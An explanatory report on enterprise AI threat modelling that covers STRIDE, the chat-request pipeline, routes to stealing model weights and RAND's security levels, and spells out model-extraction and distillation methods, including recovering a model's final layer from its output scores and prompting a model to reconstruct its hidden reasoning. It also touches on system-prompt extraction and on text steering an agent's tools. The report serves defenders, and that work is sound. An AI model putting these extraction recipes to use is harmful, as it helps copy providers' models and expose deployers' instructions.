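# Threat modelling for enterprise AI: model theft, hijacked chat interfaces, misinformation and other threats that network-level models omit

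## What a threat model is and what an AI system adds to it

A threat model is a written account of a system, what can go wrong with it, what its owners will do about that, and whether they did enough. Security teams write one for a particular system, such as a payroll service or a chat assistant, ideally before anyone attacks it. They start from the assets, meaning anything whose loss, corruption or misuse would harm the organisation or its users. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a Microsoft memo that shaped much of later practice, counts as a threat any event that could harm a system's resources, "malicious or otherwise". This breadth matters for AI because a chat assistant can give a customer a false answer without being attacked.

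### Four questions, asked of a web shop

Practitioners often organise threat modelling around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Fifteen practitioners adopted these questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* One of them, the consultant Adam Shostack, dates his work on the wording to 2006–2014 in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). He defends the plain wording because an executive and an engineer can both answer "what can go wrong?" without first agreeing on what counts as a threat.

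In a web shop, customers order through a browser, a web server handles the orders and writes them to a database, a payment company charges the cards, and warehouse staff read the database to see what to pack. Teams commonly answer the question of what they are working on by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the flows between them. In *Threat Modeling* (2006), Hernan, Lambert and colleagues set out the symbols: circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for stores, rectangles for outside parties and arrows for flows. They also gave tests for a bad diagram. For example, if somebody writes to a store and nobody reads it, the team has left out a reader, which in the shop would be the warehouse staff.

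Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. One boundary is between the browser and the web server. An attacker can send requests without using the shop's order form, so the server has to check whatever arrives. Another is between the web server and the database. The database often accepts any valid request from the web server's own account and relies on the server to decide which customer may see which order. *Threat Modeling* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003) uses this arrangement as an example of one machine trusting another. It is convenient, but anyone who can manipulate the web server can use its rights over the database. The same problem arises when an AI model sends the requests.

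The best-known checklist for answering "what can go wrong?" comes from Kohnfelder and Garg's memo, which sorted threats into six types whose initials spell STRIDE. Earlier papers on threats mostly presented experts' conclusions. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* credits the memo as the first to give other people a structured way to look for threats, although Microsoft did not make it public for more than a decade. Hernan and colleagues later paired each STRIDE type with the security property that guards against it.

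| STRIDE type | Property at stake | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | A buyer alters the price in the order that the browser sends |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A buyer denies placing an order, and the shop has no log to prove it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One customer opens another's invoice by editing an order number |
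| Denial of service | Availability | Junk orders fill the database on the busiest day of the year |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer's account gains an administrator's rights |

A team checks different parts of the diagram for different STRIDE threats. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, the team checks outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, data flows and stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six types. The types overlap a good deal, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges, and Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry about which label fits. More seriously, they warn that nobody can yet show that parts which are safe individually stay safe once connected, and that threats often appear only then.

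Shostack lists four answers to "What will we do about it?": mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The shop might mitigate password theft with a second login step, eliminate a store of identity documents by no longer collecting them, and transfer part of the card risk to the payment company. The risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether the shop can accept it. That decision belongs to the last question, which practitioners word slightly differently. The Manifesto asks about a "good enough" job, to encourage beginners. Shostack prefers plain "good" because, he argues, "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

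### What the network, host and identity layers check

The shop's own code depends on networks, machines and accounts that it shares with everything else the company runs, and companies commonly protect these layer by layer.

The network layer covers the routes that traffic takes. Its controls, mainly firewalls, check where a connection comes from, which port it uses and whether it is encrypted in transit. Meier and colleagues warned against relying on the sender's address, which is easy to fake. The host layer covers the security of the machine, including whether it has its security patches, runs unnecessary services or allows anonymous access. The identity layer covers accounts and their rights, such as whether a user is really the account holder and whether the account may open a particular file.

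Newer designs combine these checks into a single decision. *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assumes that an attacker is already inside the company network, so a request isn't trusted just because it comes from there. A gate in front of each resource checks the requester's identity and rights, the condition of the device, and circumstances such as time and location. NIST compares the space behind the gate to an airport boarding area, where all passengers who pass the security checkpoint mingle on equal terms. Because the gate can't apply policy to what happens behind it, NIST wants it as close to the resource as possible.

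In this report, a network-level threat model is one that covers only networks, hosts and identities. Threat modelling has never been limited to these. In 2003, Meier and colleagues already included a separate application layer and listed poor input validation first among its threats.

### One chat request, step by step

Suppose the shop adds an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

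That user text first goes through the same ordinary checks as in the web shop. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, traces such a request from the browser to the service's entry point, which confirms the customer's credentials, looks up what the customer may do, and only then passes the text on.

Next, the application adds its own material. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system into use, whether or not it built the model. It has written a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. These set out the refund rules, the tone and the topics to avoid. System prompts are themselves assets, because someone who changes the refund rules in this one changes the policy that the assistant follows.

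In a step called retrieval, the application then searches a store of returns policies, product manuals and old support tickets for passages that resemble the question, and adds those too. According to *Development-time threats*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, the store controls the model's behaviour much as training data does, and often holds company secrets. The textbook chapter places its databases in a high-trust zone, where a designer can reasonably assume that the data is accurate. For a retrieval store, that assumption holds if the shop's own staff wrote every entry, but not once the store takes in customer reviews or suppliers' manuals. Many assistants also keep a memory of notes from earlier conversations, which the application adds to later ones, so a false note can resurface weeks afterwards.

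The application now joins all these pieces into one text. Well-written web shop software keeps a customer's words separate from its own commands, but a language model receives the system prompt, the policy, the reviews and the complaint together, and may treat any part of them as an instruction. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary, which a firewall diagram would not show. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* notes that models do not apply access control to the data in their input. If this customer may not see another customer's ticket, the application has to leave that ticket out before the model runs.

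The model computes its reply from its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, so the file is worth stealing. If the shop has tuned the model by training it further on its own examples, that tuning data is also an asset. AWS advises giving a tuned model the same classification as the most sensitive data it was trained on. It also notes that the only fully effective way to remove a record from a model is to train a new version without that record.

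The model's reply can be a request to use a tool instead of prose. A tool is a function such as an order lookup or a refund. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A system that goes through several such steps to finish a task is an agent. If the refund tool runs with the shop's full rights, any text that can steer the model can also trigger refunds, just as a flaw in the web server exposed the database. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* therefore tells designers to build access control into the surrounding software and never to entrust it to the model. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* adds that the diagram should show where a person must approve an action.

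Finally, the output reaches the customer. It can do harm as code, for instance if the shop's page displays a reply containing a malicious script, or it can be wrong. Microsoft counts correct answers and users' trust among an AI system's assets. It says that teams tend to under-protect these assets and that failures there do the most lasting damage, but it gives no figures for that ranking. Still, a customer who gives up a valid refund because of a confident wrong answer loses money, even though no file has leaked and no server has gone down.

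### Who owns which asset

How much of this a company has to protect depends on how it gets its model. It can rent a hosted model, sending text to a provider's machines and getting replies back. It can use machines it controls to run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Or it can train its own model, or tune an existing one.

Published schemes classify AI deployments differently. AWS defines five scopes, ordered by how much of the model and its data the company owns, from an employee using a public chat website to a company training a model from scratch. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) sorts deployments by type of cloud service. OWASP separates who trains the model from who runs it. This split is more useful here because a company that runs an unmodified open-weight model has done no training but still has a model file to protect.

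| Asset | Rents a hosted model | Runs an open-weight model | Trains or tunes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider holds them | The company holds a copy of a public file: tampering matters, secrecy does not | The company usually holds them and may need to keep them secret |
| Training and tuning data | The provider's | The developer's | The company's, at least for the tuning |
| System prompts, retrieval store, memory | The company's | The company's | The company's |
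| Users' text | Goes to the provider in readable form | Stays on machines the company controls | Depends on where the model runs |
| Computing capacity | An account with the provider, with a bill attached | The company's own or rented machines | The same, plus the machines for training |
| Correct answers, sound actions, users' trust | The company's | The company's | The company's |

Some companies don't fit neatly into one column. A company that tunes a hosted model through the provider's service owns the tuning data, but the provider often keeps the resulting weights. Companies that train models also have assets to protect that aren't used in live requests. OWASP's *General controls* lists test data, training settings and experiment records.

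A company that rents a model doesn't have to list theft of the weights as a threat, but most of the other threats still apply. OWASP's decision tree for risk analysis includes model theft only for companies that train or tune a model and regard it as intellectual property. Other companies still have to worry about the supplier and about whether somebody tampered with the model before it arrived. When a company rents a model, its users' text also leaves the company unencrypted so that the model can process it, though OWASP makes the fair point that the provider may protect the text better than the company could.

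People who work on AI security also often claim that an attack on these assets can pass every network, host and identity check. For example, a customer with a valid account, a well-patched laptop and a connection that the firewall permits might send a message to an assistant they are authorised to use. The harm comes from the meaning of the message, a document that the application retrieves, or the assistant's answer. Microsoft similarly says that AI opens up routes of attack that don't fit neatly into classic threat models. The older methods may omit such threats, or security teams may have applied those methods too narrowly.

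## Model theft by copying the files

Weight theft means copying the file that holds a model's weights. The thief can then run the model without the owner's filters and monitoring. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while producing about 750 words with a stolen model costs an estimated half a cent or less. To run the model, the thief also needs to know its internal structure, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

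Other threats resemble weight theft but call for different responses. In model extraction, the thief rebuilds the model's behaviour from its answers, without taking the file. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that in April 2026 the White House accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models this way. In training data theft, the thief takes the records from which a model learned, such as customers' emails, and the harm comes from their disclosure. Unauthorised use leaves the model where it is, so the company can stop it by shutting off access, whereas it cannot recall a stolen file. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, recounts reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

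### Routes to the file

Some employees need the model weights for their work and can copy the file using a genuine login and valid access rights. A network-level threat model would list disgruntled employees as a general danger to company data, but it might not name the weights or the people who can read them. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

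Outsiders can get the same rights by stealing credentials. They trick staff into revealing passwords, guess weak ones or find exposed access keys, then extend their rights until they can access the weights. Any competent network-level threat model already lists these methods.

Companies keep models in cloud storage and in registries, which are catalogues that staff and software use to fetch the current version. A network-level model would list storage that is open to the public, provided the team knows that the copy exists. A flaw in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models, was harder to foresee. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, Google's software kit generated a predictable storage name if the user didn't choose one. It then checked that the location existed, but not that the user owned it. An attacker who had claimed the name first would receive the victim's model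 files. Because the victim's own software sent the files to an address on Google's cloud, a firewall rule that permitted Google storage would have let them through. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the flaw, and Google finished fixing it in a version released on 15 April 2026.

Attackers can also steal models through machine-learning tools, because some common formats for saving a model can run code when a program loads the file. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes an attack on Vertex AI that starts with a poisoned model in a public repository. If a company's staff deployed it, it could copy out the company's other tuned models. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the researchers did this by exploiting the permissions of custom jobs on the platform. A network-level model would cover excessive permissions and malicious programs, but a team that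 thinks of a downloaded model as data may never inspect it as it would a program.

The last route is through the memory of the machines that serve the model, where the weights normally sit unencrypted while the model is working. In May 2026 researchers disclosed a memory leak in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. An attacker could exploit it over the network without logging in, and it probably affected more than 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). *Bleeding Llama*, by Cyera, the security company that found the leak, lists users' messages, system prompts and environment variables among the leaked contents, but not weights. However, environment variables are settings that often include passwords and access keys, and one of those might give an attacker access to the stored weights. In a network-level threat model, this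 is an ordinary entry for an exposed server that needs a patch.

RAND's longer catalogue supports the same conclusion. It lists 38 attack routes in nine groups, and only five routes are specific to AI. Two of those, extraction and distillation, don't involve copying the file at all. Fifteen others concern software flaws, credentials, access control and configuration, which a network-level model routinely covers. Most of the rest, such as bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers, fall outside a model confined to networks, hosts and identities, but security teams worried about them long before they had AI models to protect. Weight theft is therefore weak evidence that older methods miss AI threats, although a team that knows nearly all the routes could still fail to recognise that it owns a file worth stealing.

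### What the size of the file changes

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 megabytes per second, so copying the file takes 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours. The largest models take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte at that speed would take more than 22 hours.

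Many companies never produce a file of that size because they tune an existing model by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works alongside the original ones. A 200-megabyte adapter takes 16 seconds to copy over the same connection. If the original model is open-weight, the thief can legally download the rest and have the company's complete tuned model.

Security staff who watch for unusual data volumes thus have hours to notice someone copying the large model, but almost no time to notice them copying the adapter. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A 200-megabyte upload therefore equals a day's text for more than 6,000 users, which would stand out on a small company's chat server but not on a developer's laptop. Monitoring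 may also miss a large model. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times and repair the damage with further training, although they tested the whole process only on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its framework from written sources and interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, estimates how feasible each attack route is for each class, and defines a security level to match each class. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

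| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people |
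| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and nobody has measured how often a system at a given level withstands an attack. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels most relevant to an ordinary company are therefore the better supported ones, but SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. A company with a valuable tuned model should probably adopt SL3's insider measures even if it doesn't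 adopt the rest of SL3.

RAND's assumption that weights are huge and therefore easier to guard does not hold for an adapter, which is small. RAND was writing about the most advanced models.

Much of the later work concerns SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, from AI labs to chip suppliers, who are drafting a standard for SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed for that level, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading AI companies are only at roughly SL3.

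*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, which makit more useful to most businesses. It counts 44 attack routes. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a thief can sometimes take it in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means limiting both the places that hold a complete insight and the people who can see it.

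### What insiders have taken

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, fits that later framework better than the original one. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. During those months he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer. It described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

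In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, but let the trade-secret counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

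The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still continued for about eleven months at one of the world's best-equipped technology companies. Two thousand pages make a small upload, so an alarm designed to detect uploads the size of model weights would have missed it. Software enforcing a rule against uploading confidential files to personal accounts would have been more likely to stop it.

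OpenAI alleges something similar on a smaller scale. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's claim that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. These files were also documents, and so far this is only OpenAI's account.

Confirmed thefts of weights are harder to find. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, and cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. For ordinary companies, the clearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 is the kind of flaw researchers demonstrated in Vertex AI, with no named victim. Thefts may be more common than these cases suggest, because a company may not notice that a file was copied and has little reason to announce it. A security team therefore can't estimate the probability of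 theft from past cases, and has to reason from what the file is worth and who can reach it.

### Controls and their gaps

A company first needs an inventory of every copy of its weights, including adapters, backups and the intermediate versions saved during training. RAND treats gathering the copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. But an inventory covers only recorded copies, and the Vertex AI flaw would have created an unrecorded one in a stranger's account.

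An organisation that keeps few copies must also decide how many people can access them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A low limit is more workable if staff can run or test the model through an interface that doesn't let them read the file, though someone still has to administer the storage behind it.

Separation of duties helps with those administrators, because no single person can both request and approve access. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights, as one of more than 100 controls. The rule stops a lone insider but not two who cooperate, and it does little about a program with standing permission to fetch the file.

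Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, but not from a person or program authorised to use the key. The weights are also normally decrypted when the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only for approved code inside a protected area of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. Even with confidential computing, a flaw in the approved code can expose the weights, and anyone allowed to query the model can still attempt extraction.

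Outbound limits cap the amount of data that can leave, whichever route the attacker used to get in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Fifty of the adapters described above would fit within that limit. A tight cap can also delay responses to customers, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether the benefit justifies the delay. Anthropic has introduced such limits, but called them "preliminary" and said it still had work to do on sophisticated insiders. An insider with physical access can also bypass the network by carrying the file out on a drive.

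### Does a company that rents its model have anything to steal?

Most of the controls above would be wasted effort for a company that only rents a hosted model. It has no weights of its own to lose, and it can do little to protect the provider's except ask questions before signing the contract.

The objection fails once the company tunes a model. The adapters in the *ModeLeak* attack belonged to customers of a cloud platform, who might well have thought of themselves as renters. Unit 42 warns that a thief could use stolen adapters to replicate a company's tuning and expose sensitive information embedded in it. How much a thief gains depends on the base model. A thief can use an adapter for an open-weight model at once, but an adapter for a model that only the provider can run is of little use except for what it reveals about the tuning data. If the provider stores the adapter and never releases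 it, the threat shifts to the company's account with that provider.

A company that has not tuned a model still needs to protect its prompts, retrieval store and provider account, but the team should list their theft under data and credentials. The team can mark weight theft "not applicable", name the provider that holds the weights, and revisit the entry when somebody proposes tuning a model.

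## Model theft by questioning the model

A company can guard every copy of its model's weights and still have the model copied, because anyone who can query it can save the answers. In model extraction, an attacker uses those answers to reproduce the model's behaviour or parameters, and every query can be an ordinary request from a paying customer.

An attacker may want to copy a model's behaviour or recover its parameters, the numbers inside it. Copying the behaviour requires a second model that gives similar answers, but its parameters need not match the original's. Recovering the parameters is feasible for simple models and so far only partly feasible for large ones.

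"Extraction" can also mean getting a chat assistant to repeat its system prompt. This reveals the deployer's instructions but no part of the model, and it usually takes a handful of questions. The deployer should write the prompt assuming a rival will read it, and keep passwords and secret thresholds out of it. Questions can also draw out personal data that a model memorised in training, but that is a privacy breach rather than model theft.

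### Solving for the parameters

Suppose a courier quotes prices online using a fixed charge, a rate per kilogram and a rate per kilometre. A competitor can work out the whole pricing model with three queries. Entering zero for both weight and distance returns $4.00, which is the fixed charge. Entering one kilogram and no distance returns $5.50, so the courier charges $1.50 per kilogram. Entering one kilometre and no weight returns $4.02, so it charges $0.02 per kilometre.

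The same method works for any linear model, which computes its score as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b, where the x's are the d inputs, the w's are their weights and b is a constant called the bias. The copier has to find d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the bias. Each exact score gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. If the form rejects zeros, the copier can use other varied inputs.

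Many credit and fraud models turn that sum into a probability p with a fixed formula, the logistic function. This does little to protect the model, because the copier can calculate ln(p/(1 − p)) to recover the original sum and then solve the equations as before.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) and ran it against commercial prediction services from Amazon and BigML. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the inputs, they used another method, changing one input at a time to find where the answer changed. They copied a credit-risk tree on BigML with 1,150 queries in less than eleven minutes.

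A large language model has billions of parameters in many non-linear layers, so nobody can solve for all of them this way, but its last step is linear. The earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, and the final layer multiplies that list by a matrix to get a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. Each list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h patterns. Anyone who collects more than h such lists can find h, the model's width, by counting the independent patterns in them. They can also recover the matrix from the same data, except for a change of coordinates that the scores don't determine.

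In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted parts of live commercial models by querying them. OpenAI's service reported probabilities for only a few of the most likely next words, but it also let customers boost the score of any word they chose. The researchers boosted words into the visible list a few at a time, then subtracted the boost to rebuild the full list. For under $20, they recovered the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

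OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, which blocked the cheap method. Its value was limited anyway, since nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. The large campaigns that companies have disclosed since then sought text from the models, especially text that shows how a model reasons.

### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher's owner hasn't authorised it.

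The copier chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands of prompts that exercise it. The teacher answers them. The copier throws out the bad answers, which is easy for code because a program can test it, and keeps the rest as training examples. The student, usually a model that already handles language well, then predicts each stored answer one word fragment at a time. After each batch, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's words more probable. The copier then tests the student and prepares more prompts for the areas where it is weak.

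The teacher model can also grade answers that the student model writes itself. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the kinds of answer that the teacher marked highly. The student picks up the teacher's judgement, but its answers need not resemble the teacher's wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek using Claude in this way, with grading rubrics.

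To someone copying a model, the most valuable output is the reasoning trace, the working that many models write before their final answer. Providers often hide it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those trained on the exact traces outperformed those trained only on summaries. Copiers who can't see the trace try to get the model to write it out again. Anthropic found DeepSeek prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

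OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a more elaborate attempt, which began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model until it reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence for this. A network-level threat model would have correctly listed the encryption and the database as sound, but it would have omitted this kind of attack.

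Copies made by questioning a model generally perform worse than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged this in his April 2026 memo on Chinese copying. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his statement that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". A weaker copy may still be good enough for someone who wants a cheaper product that does most of the same work.

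### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distil Claude. The company does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Approximate share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, use of tools |
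| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

The laboratories bought access from resellers who run large pools of accounts. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

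No single prompt needed to look suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt requesting careful, well-reasoned data analysis, which any business might send. The company recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical, synchronised patterns of traffic.

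Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The claims are specific, but outsiders can't check the underlying data, and Anthropic uses the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported.

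Network and identity teams already collect much of this kind of evidence, such as addresses, payment details and login times. They could find a copying campaign in their own logs if told to look for one, but older threat models have no entry that would prompt the search.

Usage limits on each account would not have helped much. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic does not give the length of the campaigns, but over 90 days that would be between seven and eight exchanges a day. An account used at that rate would stay well under a cap of 100 a day, and a cap low enough to stop it would drive away most honest customers.

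The average varied widely between campaigns, however. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means between 200 and 1,000, each account averaged between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges, and a limit might have caught the busiest. The later campaigns were larger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, or about 1,160 per account. If the campaign lasted all three months, that is only about 13 a day, which a programmer working with a coding agent can exceed in a morning.

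By September Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories of distilling Claude and attributing 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of those copying Claude had also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with it from resellers. Nobody can detect copying from purchased transcripts by looking at query patterns, because the people who asked the questions really wanted the answers.

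### The US advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, in joint advisory AA26-251A, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies write that distillation is the core of how these companies develop their own models.

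The companies sent their requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and aggregators that offer many models through one connection and strip out details about the user. A grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" got around the bans on use from China. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another.

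The agencies recommend three defences. Providers should look for signs of copying, such as new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. They should share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, since each sees only part of a campaign. They should also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the copied models perform worse.

The document has weak points as evidence. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) rightly treats as an inference and a much smaller claim than state direction. Some of the dates don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The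 list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors are a reason not to rely on the model-by-model lists, but they don't disprove the campaigns, which Anthropic and OpenAI describe independently.

China rejects the whole account. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026) report that statement in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, and add that the agencies published no evidence. In July the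 ministry had accused US companies of distilling Chinese models. None of the six Chinese companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

A narrower objection accepts that the campaigns happened but denies that they were theft. It holds that the wrong is a breach of contract, because the provider still has its model and chose to sell the answers the copier received. The agencies' text partly supports this, since the violation they name is of the companies' terms of use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing the American companies for training on their work without permission. But Anthropic's September account includes the use of stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, which is wrong whatever one thinks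 of distillation. The legal label matters little for a threat model, because a company whose rival has copied its pricing model loses the same business either way.

### What an ordinary company has that is worth copying

Few companies will face a network of 24,000 accounts. Most companies' models are also smaller and narrower, so they are much cheaper to copy. The costs below are rough estimates. Those for the tuned assistant assume 50,000 training examples at one cent per answer.

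| Model | Who might copy it | Likely cost in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pricing or credit score with 30 inputs, exact scores shown | Competitors, brokers | 31 queries |
| Credit decision tree that shows its confidence | Competitors, applicants looking for loopholes | About a thousand, going by the BigML case |
| Fraud filter that only accepts or declines | Fraudsters | Possibly thousands, each needing a plausible order and a card |
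| Support or drafting assistant tuned on the company's own examples | Competitors | 50,000 answers, or $500 |
| Rented model with a system prompt and retrieval | Competitors curious about the prompt | A handful, for the prompt alone |

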